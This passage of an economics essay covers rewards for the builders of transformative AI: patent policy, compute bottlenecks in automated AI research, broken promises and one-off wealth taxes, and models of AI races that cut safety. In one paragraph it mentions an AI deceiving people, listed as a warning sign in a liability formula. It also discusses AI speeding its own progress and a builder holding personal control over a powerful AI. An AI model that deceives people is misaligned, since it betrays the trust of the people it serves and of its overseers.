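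The percentages come from *Technology Transfer* (1998), a report by GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress. The report notes that companies had kept only a "small number" of patents, a qualification the article omits. GAO also found no database or study that isolated the act's effect, although officials at the agencies and universities it visited thought the act was working.

Rebecca Eisenberg, a legal scholar, had already identified a more serious problem in *Public Research and Private Development* (1996). The Department of Defense, which accounted for 63% of the government's patents, generally let its contractors keep their inventions if they wanted them. Most of the government's collection therefore consisted of inventions that the firms best placed to develop them had already turned down. The patents that firms chose to keep probably are used more, but comparing the two groups is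 misleading because the inventions left to the government were less attractive to begin with.

Recipients of federal research money declined to own about 21% of their inventions between 2020 and 2024, most often because the inventions had little commercial potential, according to GAO's *Technology Transfer* (2026).

Agencies that kept better inventions licensed more of them. The Department of Health, Education and Welfare was more reluctant than the Pentagon to give up ownership, and by 1976 it had licensed 75 of its 325 patents. That rate of 23% is close to the 25% to 30% for patents that companies held. The sample is small, and some of the licences may have been exclusive. Still, the gap between government and company licensing rates, which looked at least fivefold, nearly disappears when the government's patents are not mostly for inventions that companies didn't want.

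Licences are also a poor measure of use, because companies could use government inventions without asking for one. A 1968 study by the consultancy Harbridge House, which Eisenberg discusses, found that among contractors with experience in the field, 23.8% of inventions reached the market when the contractor held the patent and 13.3% when it did not. That difference is much smaller than in the famous comparison, and some of it probably also comes from contractors keeping the inventions they thought most promising.

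The same study contains much better evidence for the commercialization argument. Until 1962, drug companies tested compounds for free for scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH then asked the companies to sign an agreement that limited their right to patent new uses they discovered. Almost all refused, and the testing stopped until the government revised the terms in 1968. The scientists and companies were largely the same throughout, so the change in rights probably explains much of what happened. It may not explain everything, since the agreement also gave the companies less control over reporting results, and they worried about mixing government research with their own.

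Exclusive rights are not always necessary, as an example from biotechnology shows. Stanford and the University of California held patents on the basic technique for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, and licensed it to any firm that would pay. The technique contributed to 2,442 products and $35 billion in sales, according to So and colleagues, who see no reason to think that companies needed exclusive rights to adopt it. Stanford's licensing manager called the programme "really a tax". But the technique was a research tool that many firms could use immediately. The expensive testing was still to come on each product, and firms could still seek patents on the drugs they made with the technique.

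The Congressional Research Service's *The Bayh-Dole Act* credits the act with helping new technologies emerge from American companies, and the NIH episode makes that fairly believable for medicines. The 28,000 patents add little to the case, because they cannot show that a typical AI-generated invention would go unused without an owner, let alone how much the owner should get.

The commercialization argument also supports paying whoever develops the product, who may have had no part in building the AI. De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman illustrate this by imagining a world where everyone knows every useful compound. They suggest that a government could auction the exclusive right to test and sell each one, much as it auctions radio frequencies, though they have not worked out the details.

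Suppose a compound costs $1 billion to test, including a normal return and an allowance for failure, and exclusive rights to it should bring in $1.6 billion. Firms would bid up to $600 million for the rights. If the bidding is competitive, the public gets most of that surplus, and the winner covers its costs and earns a normal return. The AI's owner gets nothing from the auction, because the bidders already know anything it could sell them. Alternatively, a public body could pay for the trials and let every manufacturer make the drug. Patients would avoid monopoly prices, but officials would have to choose which compounds to test.

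### Bottlenecks in automated research

Research to improve AI also has bottlenecks. An AI that can think of 1,000 experiments in a minute may still have to wait for computers to run them. If so, developing a better AI will remain expensive even when AIs do most of the research.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily AI companies can replace computing power with researchers. They used the elasticity of substitution, which describes how much a firm changes its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes. If the elasticity is above one, researchers can largely make up for a shortage of computing power. If it is below one, extra researchers, human or artificial, eventually achieve very little without more computing power.

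The data consist of 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In the first model, the elasticity was 2.58. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the firms bought much more of it per employee, as one would expect if computers can substitute for people. The second model measured computing power by the number of experiments a firm could run at close to the size of its largest systems. Those systems grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as computing power itself became cheaper. In this model, the elasticity was about zero, which would mean that more researchers without more experiments produce no extra progress.

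The two models give opposite answers, and the data are too weak to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research always used a third as much computing power as training. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if that ratio changed much over time.

There is some reason to doubt the ratio. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, while final training runs took 10%. The two sources may define research differently, but nine to one is far from one to three. The estimate also suggests that testing ideas accounts for much of the cost of AI research.

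Cunningham and colleagues examine whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress without more researchers or computers. They list several possible obstacles, including shortages of human judgement, data and computing power for experiments. They also explain how progress could come in spurts. Suppose training a system involves two steps that cost 50 each, and AI can improve only the second. Cutting that step to 5 reduces the total from 100 to 55, but cutting it again, to 0.5, reduces the total only to 50.5. The first step now accounts for nearly all of the cost, so improving the second further hardly matters.

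They estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise in an index of AI capability made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough figure for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, though they stress that the calculation is uncertain and that the figure has been rising. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) likewise concludes that AI has not reached the threshold but is probably approaching it. It finds mixed evidence on the question that divides Whitfill and Wu's two models. Limited computing power would prevent a software-only explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they do.

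People may be a bottleneck as well. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a set of tasks that all contribute to the result and cannot easily replace one another. It leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments to isolate the effect of limited human work. As AI improves, people do a smaller share of the tasks, but the model assumes that share never reaches zero. Transformative AI might prove that assumption wrong.

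In October 2026, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that by late November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was describing AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Perhaps AI was doing much more of the work while people remained the slowest part of the process. In that case, human guidance was still a cost in late 2026, but it would be unwise to count on that lasting.

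### Steering scarce computers and laboratories

As long as computers and laboratories are scarce, access to them has to be rationed, and prices are one way to do it. A computing centre might have 1,000 hours to sell and three teams that each need 500. The first expects its project to be worth $9 million, the second $6 million and the third $2 million. At any price between $4,000 and $12,000 an hour, only the first two teams would buy time.

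The price sorts the projects the same way whoever gets the money. If the government taxes away half of the centre's revenue, the first two teams still outbid the third. But the tax may affect whether anybody builds another centre. Owners of new chips, power stations and laboratories need to cover their costs and earn a normal return, and a high price is a sign that more would be useful. But when a shortage lasts because nobody can connect new buildings to the electricity grid for several years, the extra profit earned in the meantime adds no computing power.

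This gives the owners of scarce equipment a claim to some reward, which the people who built the first transformative AI share only to the extent that they own the equipment. It also matters little whether the price reflects the founders' ambitions or a research agency's budget. An agency could buy computing time at the market price and give it to the scientists with the best proposals, just as grants already pay for laboratory equipment.

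Profit also funds progress in the models of Cunningham and colleagues, where better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more computers, which lead to better AI. Taking that revenue from a growing company could therefore slow it down. This is a reason to let the company reinvest its earnings, but it applies equally whether the founders own 20% of the shares or 2%, because their stake doesn't affect how well the computers work.

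Market prices can also direct equipment to the wrong projects. A project that would save many poor people may lose out to one that slightly improves a product for rich customers, because the rich can pay more. The antimalarial drugs that Arrow described came from a publicly directed effort with no patents. Grant committees make different mistakes, such as favouring familiar ideas, so the need to allocate scarce resources does not settle whether markets or governments should do it. Either way, someone has to pay the running costs, and neither method requires giving anyone a permanent share of everything the equipment helps to discover.

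### Status stays scarce

No technology can put everybody in the top tenth. Keynes made a similar point, as Beebe recounts, in the essay where he predicted the end of the economic problem. He divided human needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which they satisfy only by rising above their neighbours. He thought people might soon meet their absolute needs, but that the relative ones might be insatiable. The economist Fred Hirsch later called shortages of this kind social scarcity.

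Beebe's doubts about Lemley rest partly on these relative needs, but he thinks economists overemphasize rank. Many people buy unusual things because they want to be different, not superior.

The law already helps keep some objects rare. In a 1955 case that Beebe (2025) describes in *Intellectual Property Law and the Dream of Post-scarcity Society*, a company sold a $30 electric copy of a prestigious clock that cost $175. Nobody who bought the copy thought it was the original, but an American court stopped the sales, partly because visitors to the buyers' homes might be fooled. Singapore's Court of Appeal later took the opposite view and allowed a cheaper watch with a flower pattern much like Louis Vuitton's. So societies have some choice about how much of this scarcity to protect. Beebe calls the law's role in protecting it largely reactionary.

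Buyers may also come to value human work for its rarity. *AI, Innovation, and the Fight Over Intellectual Property* (Daniels School of Business, 2026), which summarises research by Emery, Döttling and Zhao, points to evidence that consumers prefer art, music and books by humans, even when they cannot tell the difference. It suggests that intellectual property could then reward human involvement for its own sake. That might be a good reason to protect a novelist's income, but it is little reason to reward the owner of a machine that writes novels.

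Positional scarcity answers one objection to large rewards, which is that they would stop motivating people once food and houses were nearly free. A fortune could still motivate people who want the best view in the city.

If builders are motivated by rank, though, their reward doesn't have to be vast. Suppose three builders expect to be worth $100 billion, $50 billion and $20 billion. A 90% tax on all large fortunes would leave them with $10 billion, $5 billion and $2 billion. Their order would be the same, and so would each person's chance of outbidding the others for the best view. But a tax on AI's builders alone would put them behind people who had made their money in property or oil. The desire for rank is therefore a reason for treating builders no worse than other rich people, but not for letting fortunes be so large.

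Money is only one way to stand out. Beebe notes that academics and free-software programmers earn distinction through what they create and give away. A builder who mainly wants to be known for having made transformative AI can get that recognition with a much smaller stake, although one who wants to own the tallest building in every city would still need the larger stake.

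## The case for keeping promises already made to builders

Once transformative AI exists, paying its builders cannot affect whether it gets built. If rewards are only incentives, society might as well keep the AI and withhold the fortune. The usual objection is that a government that does this will struggle to get anyone to invest on its word again. That objection depends partly on whether the government will still need people's trust after machines have taken over inventing.

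### Time inconsistency

A promise is time-inconsistent if it is worth making but no longer worth keeping once the other side has acted on it. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) uses patents as an example. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to refuse the patent and let everyone use the invention at cost.

Suppose a builder can spend 60 on an invention that is worth 300 to society under competition. The government promises a monopoly that will earn the builder 100 and cause a deadweight loss of 30.

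| What happens | Builder | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody invents | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The builder invents and the government keeps its promise | 40 | 170 | 210 |
| The builder invents and the government breaks its promise | −60 | 300 | 240 |

Once the builder has spent the 60, breaking the promise raises the total by 30 and leaves everyone else 130 better off. But a builder who expects this will not invent, so everyone gets nothing. The government does worse because it is free to choose the best policy at each moment.

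This can happen even if the government is neither greedy nor short-sighted. Kydland and Prescott assume that it pursues a fixed goal that everyone agrees on, and that it considers the whole future. Its difficulty is that by the time it chooses, it can no longer affect what the builder did earlier. In their two-period model, the best plan made in advance takes account of something that the later government ignores:

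(effect of the expected policy on how much people build) × (effect of that extra building on society)

A promise to AI's builders is useful only if they respond to it and if more or faster building is good for everyone. If either condition fails, the government loses nothing by deciding later.

The builder doesn't need to be certain that the government will pay. For a builder who doesn't mind risk, investing 60 for a promised 100 breaks even if the chance of payment is 60%.

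### Why a fortune is tempting to tax

Cancelling a patent reduces deadweight loss, but taking away shares in an AI company might not, because the shares need not raise any price. The government may still want to take them, because it needs revenue and most taxes discourage something useful. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), published when the two won the Nobel prize in economics, works through a case of this kind.

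People first decide how much to save, and later how much to work. A government that could fix its tax rates in advance would tax both savings and wages, with the lower rate on whichever responds more to tax. But if it sets the rates after people have saved, a tax on savings can no longer discourage saving, so the government should take 100% of the income from savings before it raises the rest of its money from wages. People foresee this and save nothing, so the government has to raise all the money from wages. Everybody ends up worse off than if the government had committed to the original rates.

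AI stock would be a similar target for taxation once the AI was running. Taxing it could not undo the research, and might allow lower taxes on everyone else.

### The last round

Governments mostly protect patents and savings, perhaps because they expect to need inventors and savers again. The Royal Swedish Academy describes how economists applied the theory of repeated games to inflation and showed that a government can sometimes make its policy believable by building a reputation for sticking to it.

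Suppose, in the builder example, that if the government breaks its promise once, nobody will ever again invent in reliance on such a promise. After each invention there is a chance, *d*, of another opportunity that needs a human builder, so the government can expect *d* / (1 − *d*) more of them. If it counts everybody's gains equally, breaking the promise brings a one-off gain of 30 and a loss of 210 for each future invention, so it should keep its promise if *d* is at least one in eight. For a government that cares only about people other than the builder, the gain is 130 and the loss per invention is 170, so *d* must be at least 43%. While people do the inventing, *d* is close to one and both governments should pay.

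The last-round problem arises if transformative AI makes all later inventions, because *d* then falls to zero and the government no longer has this reason to pay the people who built the AI.

A last round can also affect the rounds before it. If everybody knows that the tenth invention will be the last that people make, the government has no reason to pay for it, so nobody makes it. The ninth is then effectively the last, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first. Kydland and Prescott point out that this backward reasoning needs a final period to start from. Nobody knows which human invention will be the last, so trust need not collapse completely. But the builders of transformative AI would have more reason than most inventors to suspect they were in the last round.

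Builders who fear confiscation might invest less. They might also build anyway and look for protection that doesn't depend on the government's goodwill, such as assets abroad, political influence or personal control over the AI. Personal control could be very dangerous, since somebody with enough control over a powerful AI might be able to defend their property without the courts. It is hard to tell how much fear of confiscation adds to this danger, because ambitious people may want control even when their money is safe.

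### Would the government still need to be trusted?

The last-round argument assumes only future inventors are watching whether the government keeps its promises. But governments also borrow money, promise pensions, sign treaties and ask companies to build power stations that will take decades to pay for themselves. If computers and energy stay scarce after AI has taken over research, somebody will still have to invest in them. People who can no longer earn a wage may also depend on the government's promise to keep paying them an income.

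How much these people should worry depends on why they think the government broke its word. A pensioner may see no threat in a special tax on trillionaires, but the owner of a new chip factory may see one, particularly if the government's only justification for the tax was that it no longer needed the builders. Other promises are therefore a reason to treat builders according to rules that make sense for everyone, but not necessarily to give them everything they hoped for.

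The second factor in Kydland and Prescott's calculation matters here too. Suppose the invention in the example also carries a one-in-ten chance of an accident that would cost society 3,000. The expected harm is 300, so even if the promise is kept, building the invention leaves society 90 worse off on average. If nobody believes the promise and the builder therefore doesn't build, society is better off.

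Kydland and Prescott's other early example has this form. People build houses on a flood plain because they know the government will then build dams to protect them. It would be better if the government could commit to not helping, since then nobody would live there. Someone who thinks companies are building AI too quickly might argue that the promise of a vast fortune encourages them in the same way that the promise of a dam encourages people to build on the flood plain.

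Still, a promise that nobody believes is a poor way to slow builders down. It may discourage cautious investors but not those who expect to defend their gains by other means. Openly promising a smaller reward, and then paying it, would weaken the motive to build while giving builders less reason to fear the government.

### Bostrom's case for secure ownership

Bostrom's "Open Global Investment" paper makes the fullest case for protecting investors in AI. It proposes that one or more companies develop artificial general intelligence, and that people and governments around the world be free to buy their shares. The host government, probably the United States, would set safety rules and could stop a company from releasing a product or developing a more powerful system. In return, it would give up some of its power to seize the company, for example by committing not to nationalize it, impose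 special punitive taxes on it or make foreign shareholders sell. Bostrom thinks this is close to how companies already develop AI, and doesn't claim to be very confident that it is the best arrangement.

His first reason is that courts, companies and investors already understand property rights, whereas a new international body would take years to set up and might not work. Private investors would also supply the money, so governments would not need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars. And existing AI companies are more likely to accept the plan than one that would shut them down or take them over.

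Wide ownership is supposed to make the arrangement last. Politicians and rich people who own shares would have a personal reason to oppose confiscation. Rival countries could profit from an American company's success instead of only fearing it, and Bostrom thinks this might slightly reduce their willingness to race.

He expects confiscation to be a real danger. American weapons makers have protected themselves fairly well by lobbying, hiring former officials and putting factories in politically important districts. But an AI company would employ few people for its size, and the public might blame it for destroying jobs. If it also made enormous profits or became central to national security, it would be an attractive target.

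Bostrom suggests several defences beyond pledges and lobbying. The company could keep data centres and copies of its AI abroad, so that no single government could seize everything. Foreign countries could also hold cryptographic keys that keep the American data centres running. With nine countries, for instance, the data centres might need a regular signal from at least four. No country could shut them down alone, but any six could do so together if they thought the United States was violating their rights. This arrangement would protect investors against theft, but it could also let foreign governments punish a tax increase that American voters had chosen for good reasons.

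Bostrom also argues that treaties offer weaker protection than the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property. Foreign shareholders can sue under the amendment too. He cites two agreements that the United States did not keep. During the Second World War, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that their countries would continue to cooperate fully on atomic energy after the war. Once the bomb worked, Congress passed the McMahon Act of 1946, which cut Britain off, and Britain developed its own weapons at great expense. An 1868 treaty guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux, but the US Army seized the land after prospectors found gold there.

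The atomic agreement also illustrates the last-round problem, because the United States broke it after its partner had helped with the hardest part. Bostrom acknowledges that constitutional rights have sometimes failed as well. In 1935, the Supreme Court allowed the government to cancel clauses that promised creditors payment in gold, and many Japanese Americans lost property when the government interned them during World War II. He stresses that such cases are rare, but they happened in a depression and a war, and the arrival of transformative AI might be at least as disruptive.

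Bostrom also argues that open investment would be fairer than an American state project, which would leave the about 95.8% of the world's people who live outside the United States with no ownership. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from zero, when everyone has the same, to one, when a single person has everything. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's stock ownership and 0.96 for a project that only Americans own, in equal shares. Taxes on the company's profits would spread its benefits further.

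The comparison assumes that people would own AI companies in roughly the same proportions as they own stocks generally. If founders and early investors keep large stakes, ownership could be much more concentrated. Bostrom's illustrative company reserves some shares with 1,000 votes each for founders and other key parties. His argument therefore supports secure property more than it supports vast fortunes for founders. A pension fund in Kenya and a founder in San Francisco can hold equally secure shares even if they pay very different tax rates.

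### The objection about windfalls

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, objected in the comments when the paper appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss AI risk. Dai had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, to avoid contributing to existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe). When Dai commented in 2025, Anthropic was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion.

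Dai complained that the plan seemed to legitimize enormous returns, or extra influence over the future, for founders and early investors who had made such a catastrophe more likely. Dai found this hard to accept on grounds of either fairness or incentives, and criticized the paper for not discussing it.

In reply, Bostrom asked whether AI should be held to a different standard from the rest of the economy, where people's incomes have little to do with their effect on existential risk. He wrote that one could argue for a presumption against retroactively confiscating the gains of people who invested time or money under the existing rules. He suggested that people who disapprove of the builders might show it by praising them less. He also noted that governments could still redistribute under his model, for example by adding 10 percentage points to the tax rate on incomes or capital gains above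 $1 trillion, although rates approaching 100% would amount to confiscation.

On a gain of $3 trillion, that extra tax would be $200 billion. The founder would keep most of the other $2.8 trillion, depending on ordinary taxes, so the example does little to answer Dai's objection. But Bostrom presents it only as an illustration, and his model allows much higher rates.

The presumption is a better answer on fairness than on incentives. Someone who followed the rules has a reasonable complaint if the government later changes them only for him. But if the expectation of keeping a large fortune encourages people to risk everybody's lives, it does so before transformative AI exists. Confiscating the fortune afterwards can't prevent that unless builders expected it. Dai's point about incentives is therefore mainly a reason to announce lower rewards now.

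Another commenter thought that liability might be enough, and cited a proposal by the economist Robin Hanson. Under its formula, an AI company that caused harm *H* would owe

(*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*

where *N* is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm, such as an AI deceiving people or its owner failing to monitor it. The government would choose *M* and *F* beforehand. If *M* is $10 million, *F* is two and three warning signs contributed, a company that did $90 million of damage would owe $800 million. Builders could hardly call this retroactive, because they would know the formula when they decided what to build. But a company might be unable to pay for a very large accident, which is why the commenter suggested compulsory insurance, and nobody could collect damages after human extinction.

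### Taxes announced in advance, general taxes and confiscation

People who speak of breaking promises to builders may mean very different policies. The legal scholar Kaplow notes that a government can apply a new rule only to later activity, apply it from now on to existing investments, or apply it retroactively.

A government that announces a tax before anyone builds breaks no promise, because it has misled nobody. In the earlier example, a 30% tax would leave the builder 70 of the promised 100, which still covers the cost of 60. A 50% tax would leave only 50, so the builder would not build, and the government might regret that.

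Suppose instead that the government waits until the AI exists and then puts a 20% tax on every large fortune, whether it came from AI, oil or property. The builder keeps 80%. Investors know that governments often change tax rates, so share prices probably already reflect some chance of higher taxes. If so, people who bought recently got a discount for taking that risk, and they keep it even if the tax never comes.

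A special law that takes the whole 100 from this one builder is much harder to defend. If builders think such a law has more than a 40% chance of passing, the project is worth less than 60 to them. There is also less to stop the government from going too far, because a tax aimed at a handful of people costs most voters nothing.

Special taxes also tempt governments to judge a reward by the cost of the project that succeeded. A builder that spends 60 on a project with a one-in-four chance of success needs a prize of 240 to break even on average. A law that let the winner keep only 60 might seem fair because it covered the costs, but the builder's average return would be 15, a loss of three-quarters of the investment.

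### What one-off levies have done

Economists have long studied the capital levy, a one-time tax on existing wealth. Keen (2013), in *Once And For All*, compares it to leaving $40 on the kitchen table and waking to find $30 and a thank-you note from the government. If you didn't expect this and are sure it won't happen again, you have no reason to change what you do.

Both conditions are hard to meet. *One-off wealth taxes* (O'Donovan, 2021) explains that once a government has worked out how to value and collect everybody's wealth, it can more easily do so again. But taxpayers may believe that a levy is a one-off if the reason for it is clearly exceptional. Surveys of the levies that followed the two world wars found that doubts about this were not a significant problem, because the taxes paid for wars that governments hoped not to repeat.

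After the First World War, levies in Germany and Austria drove a lot of money abroad, Hungary soon repealed its levy, and Czechoslovakia raised only about half of what it expected. Keen concluded from a historical survey that capital levies had distorted behaviour badly and rarely raised much money. O'Donovan objects that the survey concentrated on the years after the First World War, and that most levies after the Second World War did better. West Germany's levy took 50% of taxable wealth over 30 years, and by one estimate raised 71.4% of a year's national income. The French levy raised only 4.7%, even with an extra charge on wealth gained during the war.

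The evidence is not good enough to show exactly how these taxes affected investment. *Taxing Wealth and Enrichment* (2026), a study of the French levy, notes that such taxes left few statistics apart from revenue figures. High inflation reduced the real value of what people paid. The wars had also destroyed much of Europe, so the results may not apply to a rich country in peacetime. The German case does at least show that a country can still have a market economy after its government takes a large share of private wealth.

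A promise to tax AI fortunes only once would be unusually believable, because transformative AI can arrive for the first time only once. That same fact also weakens the government's reason to pay the builders. But the levy would probably not surprise builders, since people have been discussing such taxes for years. They could consider a possible levy when deciding whether to build, or move themselves and their companies elsewhere before it came.

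Many post-war governments dealt with flight by taxing wealth as it stood on an earlier date. West Germany passed its law in 1952 but used valuations from June 1948. Proposition 40, drafted for California's November 2026 ballot, took a similar approach. According to the Hoover Institution's *CA Decides*, it proposed a one-time tax of 5% on the total net worth of residents with $1 billion or more. The California Budget & Policy Center's *Billionaire Tax Explained* notes that the tax would apply to people who lived in the state at the start of 2026, so those who left before the vote would still owe it. The centre expected a court challenge and warned that billionaires might still leave and stop paying income tax in California.

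Backdating a tax makes it harder to avoid but makes the government look less trustworthy. Kydland and Prescott saw some benefit in a delay between passing a law and applying it, so that no government could exploit decisions people had already made. But delaying a capital levy gives owners time to move their money. A government can avoid much of this conflict by setting the tax before the fortunes exist, although companies may then grow somewhere else.

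### What builders were entitled to expect

Even if the government no longer needs anybody's trust, it may still owe builders what it led them to expect. That claim depends on what they could reasonably expect, not on incentives or whether they deserve their wealth. But nobody promised them that taxes would never rise.

American law gives people only limited protection from changes of this kind. Ricochet's *A Pox on Retroactive Taxes* describes a 1976 Supreme Court case about a law that required coal companies to pay for black lung disease among miners who had left before Congress passed it. The companies had already met all their legal obligations to those miners. The court held that such laws are "not unlawful solely because" they upset settled expectations. Ricochet criticizes the decision, and a company that obeyed the law at the time has some reason to feel cheated. But the miners were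 still sick, and somebody had to pay for their care. If AI turns out to have caused people harm that its builders did not have to pay for at the time, a court might face a similar choice.

*Retroactivity in Law & Economics* describes a debate about compensating taxpayers for new rules. One argument against doing so as a general practice is that people who lose from a change in tax law ask for protection, while those who gain keep the money. This seems particularly relevant to AI companies because, in one version of Bostrom's plan, the government gives a single company tax breaks and subsidies and holds back its competitors. If its shareholders can keep what they gain from such changes, they can hardly expect the public to insure them against every change that costs them money. They would have a much stronger complaint if the government took their shares and left equally rich people in other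 industries alone.

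## The case that large shares reward dangerous racing

The promise of a large reward can affect how people build as well as whether they build, particularly if most of it goes to the winner of a race. Economists first studied such races for ordinary inventions, where the main harm is wasted research. Models of AI races add the possibility of a catastrophe that would harm everyone, including the winner.

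### Why a race attracts too much effort

In a patent race, several firms look for the same invention and only the first to find it earns anything. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury 1979) and *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (Dasgupta and Stiglitz 1980) showed that such races can attract more research than is good for society. Much of an entering firm's chance of winning comes at the expense of rivals who would otherwise have won. The firm counts this as a gain, but for society it only changes who gets paid.

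In a stripped-down version of Loury's model, an invention is worth $100 million, both to the winner and to society. Each firm that enters pays $15 million at the start and then succeeds at random, after five years on average. In a race of *n* firms, each can expect a reward, before its costs, of

*V* × *h* / (*n* × *h* + *r*)

where *V* is the value of the invention (100), *h* is each firm's yearly rate of success (0.2) and *r* is the yearly discount rate (0.05).

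A firm on its own expects 80. If a second firm enters, each expects about 44, so the two together expect about 89. The second firm adds only 9 to the value of the invention, by making it arrive sooner. The rest of its expected reward comes at the first firm's expense.

Firms keep entering until there are six, because the sixth still expects to earn 16 by spending 15. Together they spend 90 on something worth 96 to society, a gain of 6. A single firm would produce a gain of 65, although the average wait would be five years instead of ten months.

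Arrow worried that the winner captures only a small part of an invention's value, and in that case duplication matters less. If the winner still received $100 million but society valued the invention at $1 billion, four firms would be best, and a race between six would reduce society's gain by only about 1%. The waste is worst when the winner's reward approaches the whole value of the invention, so duplication is a better objection to vast rewards than to ordinary ones.

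In *The Nature and Function of the Patent System* (1977), the legal scholar Edmund Kitch proposed a way to avoid the duplication. He compared patents to mining claims on public land in the United States. A prospector who finds signs of ore can claim the area and dig without anyone else digging next to him. An early and broad patent lets one owner plan further research and license other firms to help, so rivals don't repeat each other's experiments. But if the claim is valuable, prospectors will race to stake it, so Kitch's solution may only move the race to an earlier stage.

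John Duffy, another legal scholar, sees racing as useful. In *A Minimum Optimal Patent Term*, he objects that Nordhaus's patent model fixes the date of each invention. If firms can choose when to invent, a longer patent may lead them to invent so much sooner that the patent also expires sooner.

For example, an invention might cost 200 to develop today and earn 10 a year under a patent. The development cost falls by 10% each year as related technology improves. Competing firms start work as soon as the patent's earnings would cover that cost. With a five-year patent, they wait about 13 years, and the patent expires after about 18. With a ten-year patent, they wait about seven years, and it expires after about 17, so the public gets both the invention and the right to copy it sooner. With a 20-year patent, they start at once, but it expires after 20 years. This is the usual trade-off, in which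 the public gets the invention sooner but waits longer for the right to copy it.

### When speed is the harm

Duffy's argument treats getting an invention sooner as a benefit, which is true of a better solar panel. Transformative AI is different if builders need time to learn how to control it. In the example based on Loury's model, the race between six firms left society with a gain of $6 million. If hurrying added one percentage point to the chance of an accident costing $1 billion, the expected loss would be $10 million, and society would be better off without the invention.

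Kitch's proposal looks better here, because a firm with an exclusive right to develop AI could take its time. But firms might race to obtain that right, and a single company would then control the technology. That company might also be careless about harm to other people, since it would bear only part of the losses.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this danger as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

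A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how bad the team thinks a rival's victory would be on a scale where disaster is 1. If every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team wins, and

leader's safety = lead / enmity, up to a maximum of 1

where the lead is the difference in capability between the top two teams.

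With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25, so there is a 75% chance of disaster. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would have a reason to overtake. At 0.25, the second team could overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below 0.05, which would give it an expected value of about 0.05. It expects the same from letting the leader win (0.25 × 0.2), so it gains nothing by overtaking. But if the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the second team could win with a safety of just under 0.3, giving it an expected value of just under 0.3, compared with 0.1 if the leader won.

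If enmity fell to 0.4, the leader could raise its safety to 0.5. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, it could be completely safe without losing.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer together. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and enmity is 0.8, the average chance of disaster is 79% with two teams and 90% with five. Knowing the teams' capabilities can also add to the danger. With two teams, the chance would fall to 69% if neither knew anyone's capability, including its own. Teams have a strong reason to cut precautions when they know the race is close, but without that knowledge they can't tell whether a cut would change the result.

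In this very simple model, teams choose their level of safety once, and every precaution slows them by the same amount. In reality, some precautions also make a product more useful, so builders might take them even in a close race. Armstrong and colleagues did not estimate lead or enmity for any real company, so the formula is best read as an explanation of how racing could make builders careless.

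### The gap between winning and losing

Enmity in this model depends on the gap between winning and losing, relative to the value of winning. Suppose winning is worth $1 trillion to a company, coming second is worth $200 billion and a disaster leaves it with nothing. Enmity is then 0.8. If both rewards double, enmity is still 0.8 and the leader is no less careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), which analyses agreements to give away part of the winner's profits, shows algebraically that multiplying the winner's and losers' payoffs by the same factor leaves their decisions unchanged.

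Changing only one of the rewards does matter:

| Value of winning | Value of coming second | Enmity | Leader's safety with a lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $200 billion | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| $2 trillion | $400 billion | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| $2 trillion | $200 billion | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| $1 trillion | $600 billion | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Builders become less careful because of rewards that depend on coming first. A flat tax on every AI company would therefore not slow this race, and a generous reward that the loser also received would not speed it up.

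The result assumes that builders lose only money in a disaster, but most presumably also value being alive. If survival is worth as much to a founder as winning the $1 trillion, winning is worth $2 trillion in total and coming second is worth $1.2 trillion. Enmity falls to 0.4 because the founder now loses more in a disaster. A 50% tax on both rewards would lower it further, to about 0.27, and raise the leader's safety from 0.5 to 0.75. So smaller fortunes could make builders more careful even if the ratio between the rewards for winning and coming second stayed the same, since they would have less to gain from risking their lives.

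### How much of the speed comes from the contest?

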